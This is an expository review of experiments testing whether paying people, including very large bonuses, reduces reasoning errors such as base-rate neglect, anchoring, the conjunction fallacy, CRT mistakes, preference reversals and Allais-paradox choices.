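For example, suppose one cage contains four balls marked N and two marked G, and another contains three of each. An experimenter secretly picks a cage, with a one in three chance of picking the first, and draws a ball six times, putting it back each time. The result is four Ns and two Gs. The first cage is about 1.4 times as likely as the second to produce this result, but the second was twice as likely to be picked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the balls came from the first cage is therefore only 41 per cent. Many people would still choose the first cage, because the result matches its contents exactly.

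Grether (1980, 1992) used problems of this sort and offered some participants $10 for a correct choice. According to Camerer and Hogarth, erroneous responses fell from 12 per cent without the incentive to 4 per cent with it. Participants with the incentive came closer to Bayes' rule overall but departed from it in a similar pattern. Pay therefore seems to have removed some careless errors and reduced the bias without changing its nature.

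Camerer (1987) looked for the same bias in a market where people traded risky assets after seeing samples of this kind. He raised the payoff for each asset from about 50 cents to $2.40 in 1997 money. The measured bias in prices rose from 0.09 to 0.14 for one sample and fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for another, and Camerer and Hogarth recorded no overall difference.

Some apparently stronger results come from experiments that changed more than the pay. Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that paid participants' errors were 30 per cent smaller in problems that required Bayes' rule. But they calculated the pay with scoring rules, formulas that reward people for the accuracy of their stated probabilities. Wright and Aboul-Ezz (1988) asked students to estimate how test scores, ages and starting salaries were distributed among recent business graduates. The average error was 0.04 with an incentive and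 0.07 without, but only the students with an incentive learned about the scoring rule.

Knowing the scoring rule may help people understand better what a good probability estimate is, even if they aren't paid. Camerer and Hogarth proposed adding two groups to separate this effect from the effect of pay. One would get feedback from the scoring rule but no money, and the other would earn money for accuracy without hearing about the rule.

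### Anchors

In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant. Wright and Anderson (1989) gave participants a random number and then asked them to judge a probability. Without an incentive, judgements after a high number were on average 23.5 percentage points above judgements after a low one. When the best 45 of 77 participants shared prizes worth $371 in 1997 money, the gap was 16 points, so these modest prizes removed about a third of the bias. Answers to the same question also varied less in 14 of 18 comparisons.

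Later experiments suggest that the benefit of payment depends on whether people know which way to adjust. Someone asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, knowing that the answer must be later. More effort should then move their estimate further towards 1789, the correct year. But if an experimenter supplies a random year and they don't know whether it is too early or too late, more effort could move their estimate either way.

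Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that money made people adjust further from starting points they had thought of themselves, but not from numbers the experimenter had supplied. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that motivation could also increase adjustment from supplied numbers if people were sure which way to adjust. Wright and Anderson also supplied the numbers, so their participants may have known enough about the questions to tell which way to adjust, in which case the effect of pay again depended on what people already knew.

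### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy. It describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In the simplest version of the problem, participants had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

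Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The rule is that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). Yet 85 per cent of 142 students chose the feminist bank teller statement as the more probable. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. When they asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85 per cent ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. That ranking is reasonable for resemblance, but it breaks the rule when people use it to rank probabilities.

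None of the 142 students had any money at stake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the simplest version with 361 students in California. Some received $2 for filling in the questionnaire whatever they answered, and others earned $4 if they answered correctly. Some students answered alone, and others could first talk it over in pairs or threes, though each person still gave their own answer. In additional sessions, the experimenters left the word "single" out of the description of Linda. The percentages who committed the fallacy were:

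| Condition | Flat payment | $4 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58 | 33 |
| In pairs | 48 | 13 |
| In threes | 26 | 10 |
| Alone, without the word "single" | 36 | 28 |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is "a phenomenon of no serious concern for economics". It was much less common among their students on performance pay than among Tversky and Kahneman's unpaid students, at 33 per cent compared with 85. But performance pay cannot explain about half of this 52-point difference, because the error rate was only 58 per cent among the Californian students who received a flat payment. The Californian students attended a different university from Tversky and Kahneman's, a quarter of a century later, and the sample excluded psychology students, who might have met the problem before.

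The remaining 25 points may not all be due to pay either. When Charness and colleagues offered the $4, they also told participants that the question had a correct answer, which they did not tell the flat-payment group. Someone asked which statement they "think is more probable" may think the question asks for their impression of Linda, and learning that it has a correct answer could be enough to make them look for a logical catch. To isolate the effect of the money, an experimenter would need to tell a flat-payment group that there is a correct answer.

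Removing the word "single" from the problem lowered the error rate in the flat-payment group from 58 to 36 per cent, nearly as much as the $4 bonus had. Without that word, the bonus made a difference of only 8 percentage points, two-thirds less than with the original wording. It isn't obvious why one word should matter so much, but an effect of pay that depends this heavily on wording is a poor guide to what pay does in general.

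Conversation also reduced errors. People in groups of three on the flat payment made fewer errors than people working alone with $4 at stake. If anyone who saw the answer could always persuade the others, a group of three would fail only when all three members would have failed alone, or about 20 per cent of the time on the flat payment (0.58³). The actual error rate was 26 per cent. In three of the 29 groups of three, one person answered correctly and the other two did not.

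Some critics think the Linda problem exaggerates the bias, because people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also tested a problem that is harder to misread in this way, with real money at stake. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* reports that 125 students considered a die with four green and two red faces, which the experimenters would roll 20 times. The students chose one of three sequences of colours and won $25 if theirs appeared in consecutive rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second contains the first, so RGRRR wins whenever GRGRRR does. But GRGRRR has a higher proportion of greens and looks more like the product of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the students chose it.

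The shorter sequence has about a 12.5 per cent chance of appearing in 20 rolls, and the longer one about 8 per cent, so choosing the longer sequence cost a student about $1.10 in expected winnings. Most of the students still chose the longer sequence, even though this loss was much larger than the fraction of a cent that Harrison calculated for preference reversals.

*The Conjunction Effect* describes experiments in which the fallacy remained common even when participants received an incentive and feedback for correct answers. The fallacy also appeared without a description of a person like Linda, so it does not depend on a vivid stereotype.

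Taken together, the published experiments show a small benefit from pay. Across 3,276 participants, the average rate of correct answers was about 45 per cent without performance pay and 55 per cent with it. Most individual studies did not find a significant effect, as one would expect for a difference this small in samples of ordinary size. There was no sign that larger payments worked better than smaller ones. The gain of about 10 points is much less than the 25 points in Charness and colleagues' main comparison, which is another reason to suspect that their procedure contributed to the larger gain.

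### The Cognitive Reflection Test

In a large 2019 meta-analysis, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei found that incentives had no effect on scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). But studies that pay participants may also differ from those that don't in other ways, such as whom they recruit, and these differences can hide a small effect.

Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, therefore combined only studies that directly compared people with and without an incentive. Among 2,836 participants, those with an incentive scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with an incentive would do better than about 58 per cent of those without one. They also reanalysed the 2019 data, which covered 39,385 people. When they counted only monetary incentives, both paying people and paying them more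 were associated with significantly higher scores. These associations come from comparisons between studies, so the direct comparisons are better evidence.

In Nairobi, Enke and colleagues found even less of an effect. They used six types of problem, including the CRT and two forms of base-rate problem. In five of the six, they could not distinguish the error rate with the 130-shilling bonus from the rate without a bonus. Students also took almost exactly as long to answer in both cases, so the bonus does not seem to have made them think more. But this comparison was not randomised, and a single experiment could easily miss a gain of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the Nairobi results do not conflict with the meta-analysis. Both results fall far short of the 25 per cent improvement that the forecasters expected from ordinary laboratory pay.

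### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In most of these experiments people have to give an answer, so pay can help only by improving their answers. If they are free to say "I don't know", pay can also change how sure they want to be before answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with six obscure questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in an Italian cartoon. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Some could also see advice from an AI model, and the researchers had chosen the questions because the model nearly always got them wrong.

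In the second of these experiments, with 843 participants, the stakes made people without AI advice decline to answer more often, on 41 per cent of questions instead of 32. They were no more accurate, answering 27 per cent of all the questions correctly with money at stake and 28 per cent without, presumably because effort cannot recover a detail that someone never noticed. People with access to the AI declined 2 per cent of the time without stakes and 8 per cent with them. Their correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent because they relied less on the AI's bad advice, asking for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Across the three experiments, the stakes always raised accuracy among people with AI advice, but their effect on declining was less consistent.

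Under this payment rule, people should answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Participants without the AI nearly broke even, losing about half a cent per question on average. Those with the AI answered 92 per cent of the questions even with money at stake, and lost about 6 cents on each.

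## Do very large payments remove errors on problems with a right answer?

Economists who expect high stakes to eliminate irrationality usually have in mind decisions such as choosing a mortgage or a pension, which involve far more money than a $4 bonus. The Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues comes closer to such sums, because its larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income. Students who could win it took 39 per cent longer over their answers, on average, than students who could win the ordinary bonus, but they did clearly better on only one of six kinds of problem.

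Each of the 1,236 students answered two questions for the flat payment and then two more, on a different bias, for a possible bonus of 130 or 13,000 shillings. The flat-payment results come from these same students' first two answers, not from a separate group.

The students were typical at reasoning by international standards. On the flat payment, they got 34 per cent of the two CRT questions right, compared with 36 per cent for the same questions in the 2019 meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Participants in the meta-analysis came mostly from the United States and Europe.

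### The screening problem and the card problem

One of the base-rate problems concerns screening for breast cancer. One per cent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have the disease. A woman who has it has an 80 per cent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman who doesn't has a 9.6 per cent chance. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

It helps to imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, of which only eight come from women with cancer, or 7.8 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

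P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

A common mistake is to answer 80 per cent, which is the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive. The question asks for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. That probability is much lower because healthy women greatly outnumber ill ones, so even a small rate of false alarms produces most of the positive results. A second problem, about drivers who fail a police breath test, had the same structure, and its answer is about 10 per cent.

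Each student saw one of these problems in percentages and the other in a simpler version, with whole numbers and a diagram. In the simpler version of the screening problem, 8 of the 10 women with cancer test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without it, so a student only has to see that the answer is 8 out of 103. To win the bonus, students had to come within 2 percentage points of the right answer, but Enke and colleagues accepted anything within 5 points in their main analysis.

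The card problem, known as the Wason selection task, tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule false. Each card in a deck has a number on one side and a colour on the other. A friend who sometimes lies says that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Four cards lie on the table, showing 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones should you turn over to find out whether the friend is telling the truth?

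Only a card that is both even and brown would break the rule. The 8 might be brown on the back, and the brown card might have an even number on the back, so those are the two to turn over. The 3 is irrelevant because the rule doesn't apply to odd numbers. The green card is also irrelevant, because an odd number on its back wouldn't break the rule. Many people turn over the 8 and the green card, which are the two named in the rule.

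In the familiar version, the student has to enforce a minimum drinking age of 18 in a bar. Each of four cards stands for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, soda, 16 and 25. It is easy to see that the student should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The logic is the same as in the other version, with beer in place of the even number and the 16-year-old in place of the brown card. Every student who did the card task tried both versions, in random order.

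### What the larger bonus changed

The table below shows the percentages of correct answers. The fifth column gives the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement from the smaller to the larger bonus, in percentage points. The last column shows how much longer students took with the larger bonus.

| Problem | Flat payment | 130 shillings | 13,000 shillings | Largest plausible gain | Extra time |
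|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 34 | 38 | 48 | 18 | 35% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 47% |
| Base rates, in whole numbers | 25 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 12 | 19 | 14 | 3 | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 53 | 59 | 62 | 14 | 28% |

The 10-point improvement on the CRT was the only statistically significant change between the two bonuses. Error rates still ranged from roughly 40 to 90 per cent with more than a month's income at stake. The sixth task, on anchoring, which needs a different measure, showed no improvement.

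The students' average earnings provide a rough check on these results. Including the 450 shillings for attending, students earned an average of 482 shillings with the smaller bonus and 3,852 with the larger one. Subtracting the 450 and dividing by the size of the bonus implies that about a quarter of the students won the bonus in each case.

"No effect" fairly describes the results for the two abstract problems, where the intervals include gains of at most 3 or 4 points, but it would overstate the evidence for the easier versions. On the drinking-age problem, the data are compatible with a rise from 59 to 73 per cent correct, which would mean that the larger bonus had prevented a third of the errors. On the base-rate problems in whole numbers, they are compatible with a rise from 25 to 43 per cent. Across all five problems in the table, the average gain was 3.7 points, and given the standard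 error it could be as high as about 8.

The money may have helped slightly more than the main results suggest. After the experiment, students had to recall the size of the bonus, and about two-thirds got it exactly right. When Enke and colleagues analysed only these students' answers, the average gain across the five problems rose to 5.3 points and became statistically significant. But selecting students by memory undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because those who remember a bonus of 130 shillings may differ from those who remember one of 13,000.

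The intervals may be too narrow. Everyone in a session had the same bonus, because the laboratory feared that students would be unhappy to find that their neighbours could earn a hundred times more. Enke and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for similarities between one student's answers, but not for similarities between students in the same session, who might share a time of day or a noisy room. If such similarities matter, the CRT result is less secure than it looks, and larger gains are possible on the other problems.

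The students seem to have believed the offer was real. The laboratory bans deceiving participants, the instructions stressed that the payments were real, and the longer response times would be hard to explain if students had thought the offer was a trick.

The CRT gain is about 0.20 standard deviations. Yechiam and Zeif found almost the same benefit from offering any incentive rather than none, though the incentives were usually far smaller. School tests also have right answers, and in the studies of paid pupils that Enke and colleagues reviewed, money either made no difference or raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations. One team offered twelfth-grade pupils up to $100 and found no improvement.

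### What the forecasters expected

On average, the 68 forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent with each step in pay. They predicted the results for each bonus after seeing how well students had done on the flat payment and how long those students had taken. The most accurate forecaster won $100.

The forecasters correctly predicted that errors would persist even with the larger bonus, but they overestimated how many it would prevent. Of their individual performance predictions, 56 per cent fell outside the 95 per cent confidence interval around the actual result, and nine-tenths of those were too high. They also expected the ordinary bonus to make students take about 25 per cent longer, but it made no detectable difference to the time taken.

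The average forecast for the 13,000-shilling bonus was too high on every problem, but Enke and colleagues report that it fell outside the confidence interval only for the two abstract ones, which were the base-rate problem in percentages and the card problem with numbers and colours. The experiment therefore clearly contradicts the forecasters only on those two. On the CRT and the less abstract problems, the average forecast may have been only slightly too high.

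### Is the obstacle effort or understanding?

Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these errors persist because people lack "the right way of looking at the problem", and that trying harder does not easily provide it. This is close to Camerer and Hogarth's view that effort needs suitable cognitive capital to be effective. Enke and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that larger stakes would help with the CRT, anchoring and the two friendlier versions, but not with the abstract versions. Only one of the four predicted improvements was statistically significant.

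Their case rests partly on how long students took. Among students with the same payment, an extra minute spent on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. If extra thinking really helped that little, nobody could think long enough to avoid these biases.

This is weak evidence, because students who are stuck also take longer. Some students see the right answer at once, while others may spend ten minutes and still get it wrong, and both make thinking look less useful than it is. Among students on the same payment, an extra minute on the CRT was associated with a success rate 1.8 points higher. When the larger bonus led students to spend an extra 55 seconds, their success rate rose by 10 points. If the extra time caused this rise, a minute of thought helped about six times as much as the simple correlation suggests.

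The two versions of the card problem are much better evidence. Across all levels of pay, students solved the version with numbers and colours 14 per cent of the time and the drinking-age version 57 per cent of the time. Someone who picked two cards at random would be right 17 per cent of the time. The same students faced the same logic for the same reward, so the 43-point difference can't be due to a lack of motivation or general intelligence. People already know what a violation looks like in a bar and who might be committing one, but they have to work this out in the version with numbers and colours.

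Changing the story therefore helped the students far more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred. This comparison is harder to interpret for the base-rate problems, because the easier version presented the problem differently and also had some of the arithmetic already done.

The results for students' general ability fit this account. Enke and colleagues measured ability by combining school grades with scores on a short intelligence test. Students who were one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 10 points higher on the CRT, the same gain as the hundredfold increase in the bonus produced. On the two abstract problems, they scored less than 2 points higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. If neither motivation nor general ability helps much on these problems, students probably lack something specific, such as knowing to count how many of the positive results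 come from healthy women.

Some students may also have recognised the usual mistake without finding the right answer. On the base-rate problems in percentages, 38 per cent of students with the smaller bonus ignored the base rate completely, for example by answering 80 per cent to the screening problem, compared with 27 per cent of those with the larger bonus. But the share of correct answers did not rise, so these students seem to have exchanged one wrong answer for another. We would expect this if thinking more made them doubt the answer of 80 per cent but they had no rule for working out a better one. The result needs some caution because it is one of several such comparisons and the rate with the flat payment was already 33 per cent.

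Errors on the CRT are harder to explain as a lack of concepts, because anyone who can add can check the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem without any special way of looking at it. When the students stood to win 13,000 shillings, 52 per cent of their CRT answers were still wrong. The tempting wrong answer made up 39 per cent of all answers, compared with 48 per cent with the smaller bonus.

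Overconfidence may explain more of these errors. When students were asked afterwards how sure they were, they averaged 6.2 out of 7 for both the CRT and the card problems. Larger stakes hardly changed these ratings. Enke and colleagues suggest that students may have been partly aware that their extra effort hadn't helped. But people who know they lack the skill to solve a problem should report low confidence, and these students were close to certain. Someone who feels sure that the ball costs 10 shillings sees no reason to check, whatever the prize. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the errors, however, because students spent longer when the bonus was larger, which they would not have done if they had been completely sure of their first answer.

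A more direct test of the conceptual explanation would vary teaching as well as pay. Researchers could spend five minutes teaching half the students to turn percentages into numbers of people, then offer half of each group the larger bonus. If understanding is the obstacle, the lesson should help even at low stakes, and the larger bonus might help more after it than without it. In Nairobi, the students had no teaching, no feedback on their first answers and no one to ask for advice. They could take up to 100 minutes and none of them used it all, but time alone helps less than a textbook or a knowledgeable friend would. The experiment is good evidence about what people can do unaided within an hour or so, but it doesn't show how much they would learn if a large sum gave them a reason to study for a week.

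### Is anchoring a sensible way to save time?

Enke and colleagues also claim that the anchoring task lets them reject a theory that treats anchoring as a rational use of limited thinking time. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) describe and test this theory in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*.

In their model, a person estimating a quantity starts at the anchor and considers a small change. If the new number seems more plausible, they move to it. If it seems less plausible, they may still move to it, but the less plausible it is, the less likely they are to do so. They then repeat the process. With enough steps, the influence of the anchor would disappear. But each step takes time, and early steps remove more of the error than later ones, so a sensible person stops while some bias remains. If errors cost more, the person should take more steps and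 end up less biased.

The last digit of each Nairobi student's phone number determined whether they got a low or a high anchor. Students whose number ended in 4 or less entered the first two digits of their year of birth, which gave 19 or 20. The others subtracted those digits from 100, which gave 80 or 81. They then said whether the answer to a question was higher or lower than their anchor, and estimated the answer. The questions included how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, the population of Uzbekistan and the weight of the Eiffel Tower. An estimate within 2 of the correct number could win the bonus.

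With the smaller bonus, each extra point in the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points, so replacing an anchor of 20 with one of 80 raised it by about 29. With the larger bonus, the effect was 0.51 per point. Given the standard error, the true effect with the larger bonus could be as low as about 0.35, so the larger bonus might have removed a quarter of the bias or a little more, but it didn't remove most of it.

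A simplified version of the model shows what it would predict. Suppose that thinking for *t* seconds leaves a fraction exp(−*kt*) of the original bias *D*. If each unit of error costs *S* and each second costs *c*, the person minimises

*SD* exp(−*kt*) + *ct*.

They should stop when *SDk* exp(−*kt*) = *c*, which leaves a bias of *D* exp(−*kt*) = *c*/(*Sk*). Multiplying the cost of error, *S*, by a hundred should therefore reduce the remaining bias to a hundredth. The Nairobi result is nowhere near that, so the rejection is justified if the experiment really did multiply *S* by a hundred.

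It probably didn't, because the formula, like the original model, assumes that every unit of error costs money, whereas the students were paid all or nothing. Suppose a student thinks sunlight most likely takes about 50 minutes to reach Jupiter, but is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 25 minutes. An anchor has pulled the student's estimate down to 35 minutes. Moving it back to 50 would raise the chance of being within 2 minutes of the truth from about 5.3 to 6.4 per cent. Since each question had only a one in two chance of counting, the move would be worth about 70 shillings, even with a bonus of 13,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a very large prize can provide only a small reward for correcting an anchored estimate.

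Uncertainty also weakens the test. Extra steps help little when people don't know which way to adjust, so the full model predicts that incentives will have little effect on such questions. Few students in Nairobi would have known the weight of the Eiffel Tower in hundreds of tons. Without a measure of their uncertainty, it is hard to say how large an improvement the model predicts.

The students also spent only 24 per cent longer on the anchoring questions when the bonus was larger. In the simplified version, if the time they took with the smaller bonus left 49 per cent of the bias, 24 per cent more time would leave 0.49 to the power of 1.24, or 41 per cent, which is consistent with the data. If half the original time went on reading the question, thinking time rose by a larger percentage and the prediction falls to 35 per cent, right at the edge of the range consistent with the data. The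 experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether longer thinking reduces anchoring. It is stronger evidence against the idea that people respond to a huge prize by thinking for as long as a simple cost-benefit calculation implies they should.

Lieder and colleagues' own experiment was better suited to the model, though its stakes were tiny, at most one cent per round. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants saw a bus timetable and examples of past delays, then predicted when a passenger would depart. In some rounds they lost points for each minute of error, and in some for each second they took.

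The first experiment gave participants no anchor, so Lieder and colleagues inferred from the pattern of predictions that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes. Participants moved 31.6 per cent of the way to the correct answer when errors carried no penalty, and 50.1 per cent when errors lost them points. A penalty for taking time had the opposite effect, reducing the adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 per cent. In a second experiment, which supplied the anchors, people again adjusted more when errors were penalised and less when time was.

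These results support the model's prediction that people trade accuracy against time, but they come from comparing some reward for accuracy with none. A person who loses nothing by being wrong may click without looking in some rounds. Those clicks are unrelated to the correct answer, so on average they would look like smaller adjustments from an anchor, even if the person never started from one. A fairer comparison with Nairobi would keep the bus task, with its feedback and charge for every minute of error, and raise that charge a hundredfold.

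## Do higher stakes make choices between gambles more consistent?

A choice between gambles usually has no correct answer, so higher pay cannot raise people's scores as it might on the CRT. It may make people more cautious or make their choices more consistent. Only greater consistency would support the claim that people "get it right", but many experiments have measured only caution.

The usual benchmark is expected utility theory. It assumes that each sum of money has a utility for a person, and that the person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If a gamble pays *x*₁ with probability *p* and *x*₂ otherwise, its value is

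*p* *u*(*x*₁) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*x*₂).

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the number of dollars they receive. A certain $40 is then worth 6.3 to them, and an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 5, so they take the $40 even though the gamble pays $50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion. It is consistent with expected utility theory, and so is being more cautious about large sums than small ones. A set of choices violates the theory only if no single utility function could produce it.

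### Caution grows with the stakes

Several experiments have found that people become more cautious when the sums are larger. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) summarises two that were run where incomes were low, so that the prizes could be comparatively large. Binswanger (1980) found that most of the low-income farmers he studied in rural India were averse to risk, and tended to become more so as the payoffs grew. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992) asked people in China to price gambles, and found that larger prizes made them significantly less fond of risk. But people asked high prices for gambles they owned and offered low prices for gambles they didn't, so they looked fond of risk when selling and averse to it when buying.

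Holt and Laury avoided this problem by asking for choices instead of prices. Participants saw a list of ten pairs of gambles. The safer option paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. On the first line, both options had a 10 per cent chance of paying the higher amount, and this chance rose by 10 percentage points per line to 100 per cent on the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout would choose the safer option on the first four lines and the riskier one after that. More safe choices therefore indicate more caution.

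The experimenters then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. With the largest multiple, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. Most participants also made the same choices about large hypothetical sums. The average numbers of safe choices were:

| Size of the large payoffs | Small payoffs, real | Large payoffs, hypothetical | Large payoffs, real |
|---|---|---|---|
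| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Only 19 people faced the 50-fold payoffs, and only 18 faced the 90-fold ones. Six of those 18 chose the safer option on every line where the riskier one might have paid $9. On the ninth line, where the chance of getting $9 was only one in ten, choosing the safer option lowered their expected winnings by about $136.

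Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that participants had always made the small-payoff choices before the large ones, so the order might have exaggerated the effect. When they multiplied payoffs by ten, the average number of safe choices was 6.4 among people who had already faced the small payoffs and 6.0 among those who hadn't, compared with 5.3 for the small payoffs. Holt and Laury (2005), in a reply with the same title, gave each payoff level to a separate group, so order could not affect the comparison. Multiplying real payoffs by 20 still raised the average from 5.7 to 6.7 safe choices, while multiplying hypothetical payoffs by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7.

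None of this contradicts expected utility theory, but it does contradict a popular formula for utility, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* measures aversion to risk. Under that formula, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number multiplies all the utilities by another number and leaves every choice unchanged. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible formula, in which the measure of risk aversion is

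*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)*x*^(1−*r*).

With the estimates *r* = 0.269 and *a* = 0.029, the measure of risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to 1.2 at $180. Someone who cared only about the average payout would score 0.

The theory explains caution over tiny sums less well if utility depends on a person's total wealth, as economists often assume. Winning or losing a few dollars barely changes most people's wealth, so they should choose almost entirely by the average payout. Yet about two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse when every prize was below $4. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that anyone this cautious over small sums would have to be absurdly cautious over large ones. Holt and Laury's formula avoids this problem because it applies to the money won in the experiment, not to total wealth. Their participants also seemed to choose without regard to their total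 wealth. Of the 46 people who had just won $77, 21 made the same number of safe choices in the next small-payoff round as in the first, 11 made more and 14 made fewer.

The list of choices also contains a test of consistency. When the chance of the higher amount is *p*, the riskier option's advantage in utility is

*p*[*u*(3.85) − *u*(2.00)] − (1 − *p*)[*u*(1.60) − *u*(0.10)].

The riskier option becomes more attractive as *p* rises, so someone who has switched to it should never switch back on a later line. In the first round of small payoffs, 28 of 212 people switched back at least once. In the last round, again with small payoffs, 14 did (6.6 per cent). With real payoffs 50 and 90 times as large, the rate was about 5.5 per cent, but that was only two people out of 37, too few to show a difference from the last small-payoff round. When the large payoffs were hypothetical, the rate was between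 8 and 10 per cent. On the final line, both options paid their higher amount for certain, and only two people ever chose the smaller one, both when the money was hypothetical. Practice and real payment may therefore have removed some careless choices, but there is little sign that larger real payments removed more.

### Prices that contradict choices

Preference reversals are a more serious inconsistency, because careful people commit them too. In a preference reversal, someone chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Gneezy recounts that the economists Grether and Plott (1979) expected real payment to reduce these reversals and found that it didn't. Their result was one reason Camerer and Hogarth concluded that higher incentives alone had never eliminated a violation of rationality in a replicated study.

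Grether and Plott reported that pay made reversals stronger, but this depends on how one counts them. A common measure is the percentage of people choosing the safer bet who then price the riskier one higher. Suppose 50 out of 100 people choose the safer bet without pay and 28 of them reverse, a rate of 56 per cent. If pay then leads ten of the consistent people to choose the riskier bet instead, the rate rises to 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent, although no more people have reversed.

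Collins and James (2015) note that preference reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that a later experiment made them less common. In that experiment, Grether and Cox (*The preference reversal phenomenon*, 1996) varied incentives, repetition, feedback and the way people stated their values, in markets and outside them. Other experiments with repeated auctions have significantly reduced the dollar size of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, people also came to reverse about equally often in each direction, which looks more like random error than bias. Since all of these experiments gave people practice, they do not show that a larger prize would have the same effect on a single decision.

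The method of payment can also produce reversals. People sell the bet only if a random buying offer exceeds their price, so naming a price means choosing a more complicated gamble, with the cash offers and the original bet as its outcomes. People who follow expected utility do best by naming an honest price, but others may not (Holt 1986; Karni and Safra 1987). A reversal may therefore reflect a violation of expected utility without the person's preferences being circular.

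Paying for one choice out of several at random creates a similar problem. In *Research*, an annotated list of his publications, Halevy describes an experiment he ran with Freeman and Kneeland in which online workers chose a gamble over a certain sum significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. If only one choice in ten will count, choosing the certain sum no longer guarantees receiving it. This matters a great deal for the Allais paradox, which depends on the appeal of certainty.

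### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised his test in 1952 and published it the following year, not long after von Neumann and Morgenstern had given expected utility theory its modern foundations, as Mongin (2018) relates. It asks people to make two choices. A simple way to picture them is to imagine drawing one ball from a bag of 100 numbered balls. With *X* standing for a sum of money, the payoffs are:

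| Ball drawn | First pair, safer | First pair, riskier | Second pair, safer | Second pair, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | *X* | *X* | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | *X* | 0 | *X* | 0 |
| 91 to 100 | *X* | 5*X* | *X* | 5*X* |

In the first pair, the safer option pays *X* for certain. In the second, the safer option has an 11 per cent chance of paying *X*, and the riskier one has a 10 per cent chance of paying 5*X*. Many people choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second.

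This combination violates expected utility theory. In each pair, balls 1 to 89 pay the same under both options, so they give no reason to prefer either. The other 11 balls have identical payoffs in the two pairs, so a person should make the same choice in both.

The algebra confirms this. In the first pair, the safer option has the higher expected utility if

*u*(*X*) > 0.89*u*(*X*) + 0.10*u*(5*X*) + 0.01*u*(0).

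Subtracting 0.89*u*(*X*) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(*X*) > 0.10*u*(5*X*) + 0.01*u*(0).

In the second pair, the safer option is better if

0.89*u*(0) + 0.11*u*(*X*) > 0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5*X*).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives the same condition as before. A cautious person may satisfy it when a bold person does not, but anyone who satisfies it in one pair must also satisfy it in the other. The rule that shared outcomes should not affect a choice is called the independence axiom.

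Allais thought that a rational person could break this rule. He set *X* at 100 million old francs, about $3.25 million in today's money, because he expected certainty to matter most when the gains were large compared with a person's wealth. Leonard Savage, a leading theorist of expected utility, also observed that many people would refuse even a small risk of ending up with nothing if they could have a large fortune for certain. Both gave reasons to expect more violations at high stakes, whereas economists who believe that higher stakes make people more rational usually predict fewer.

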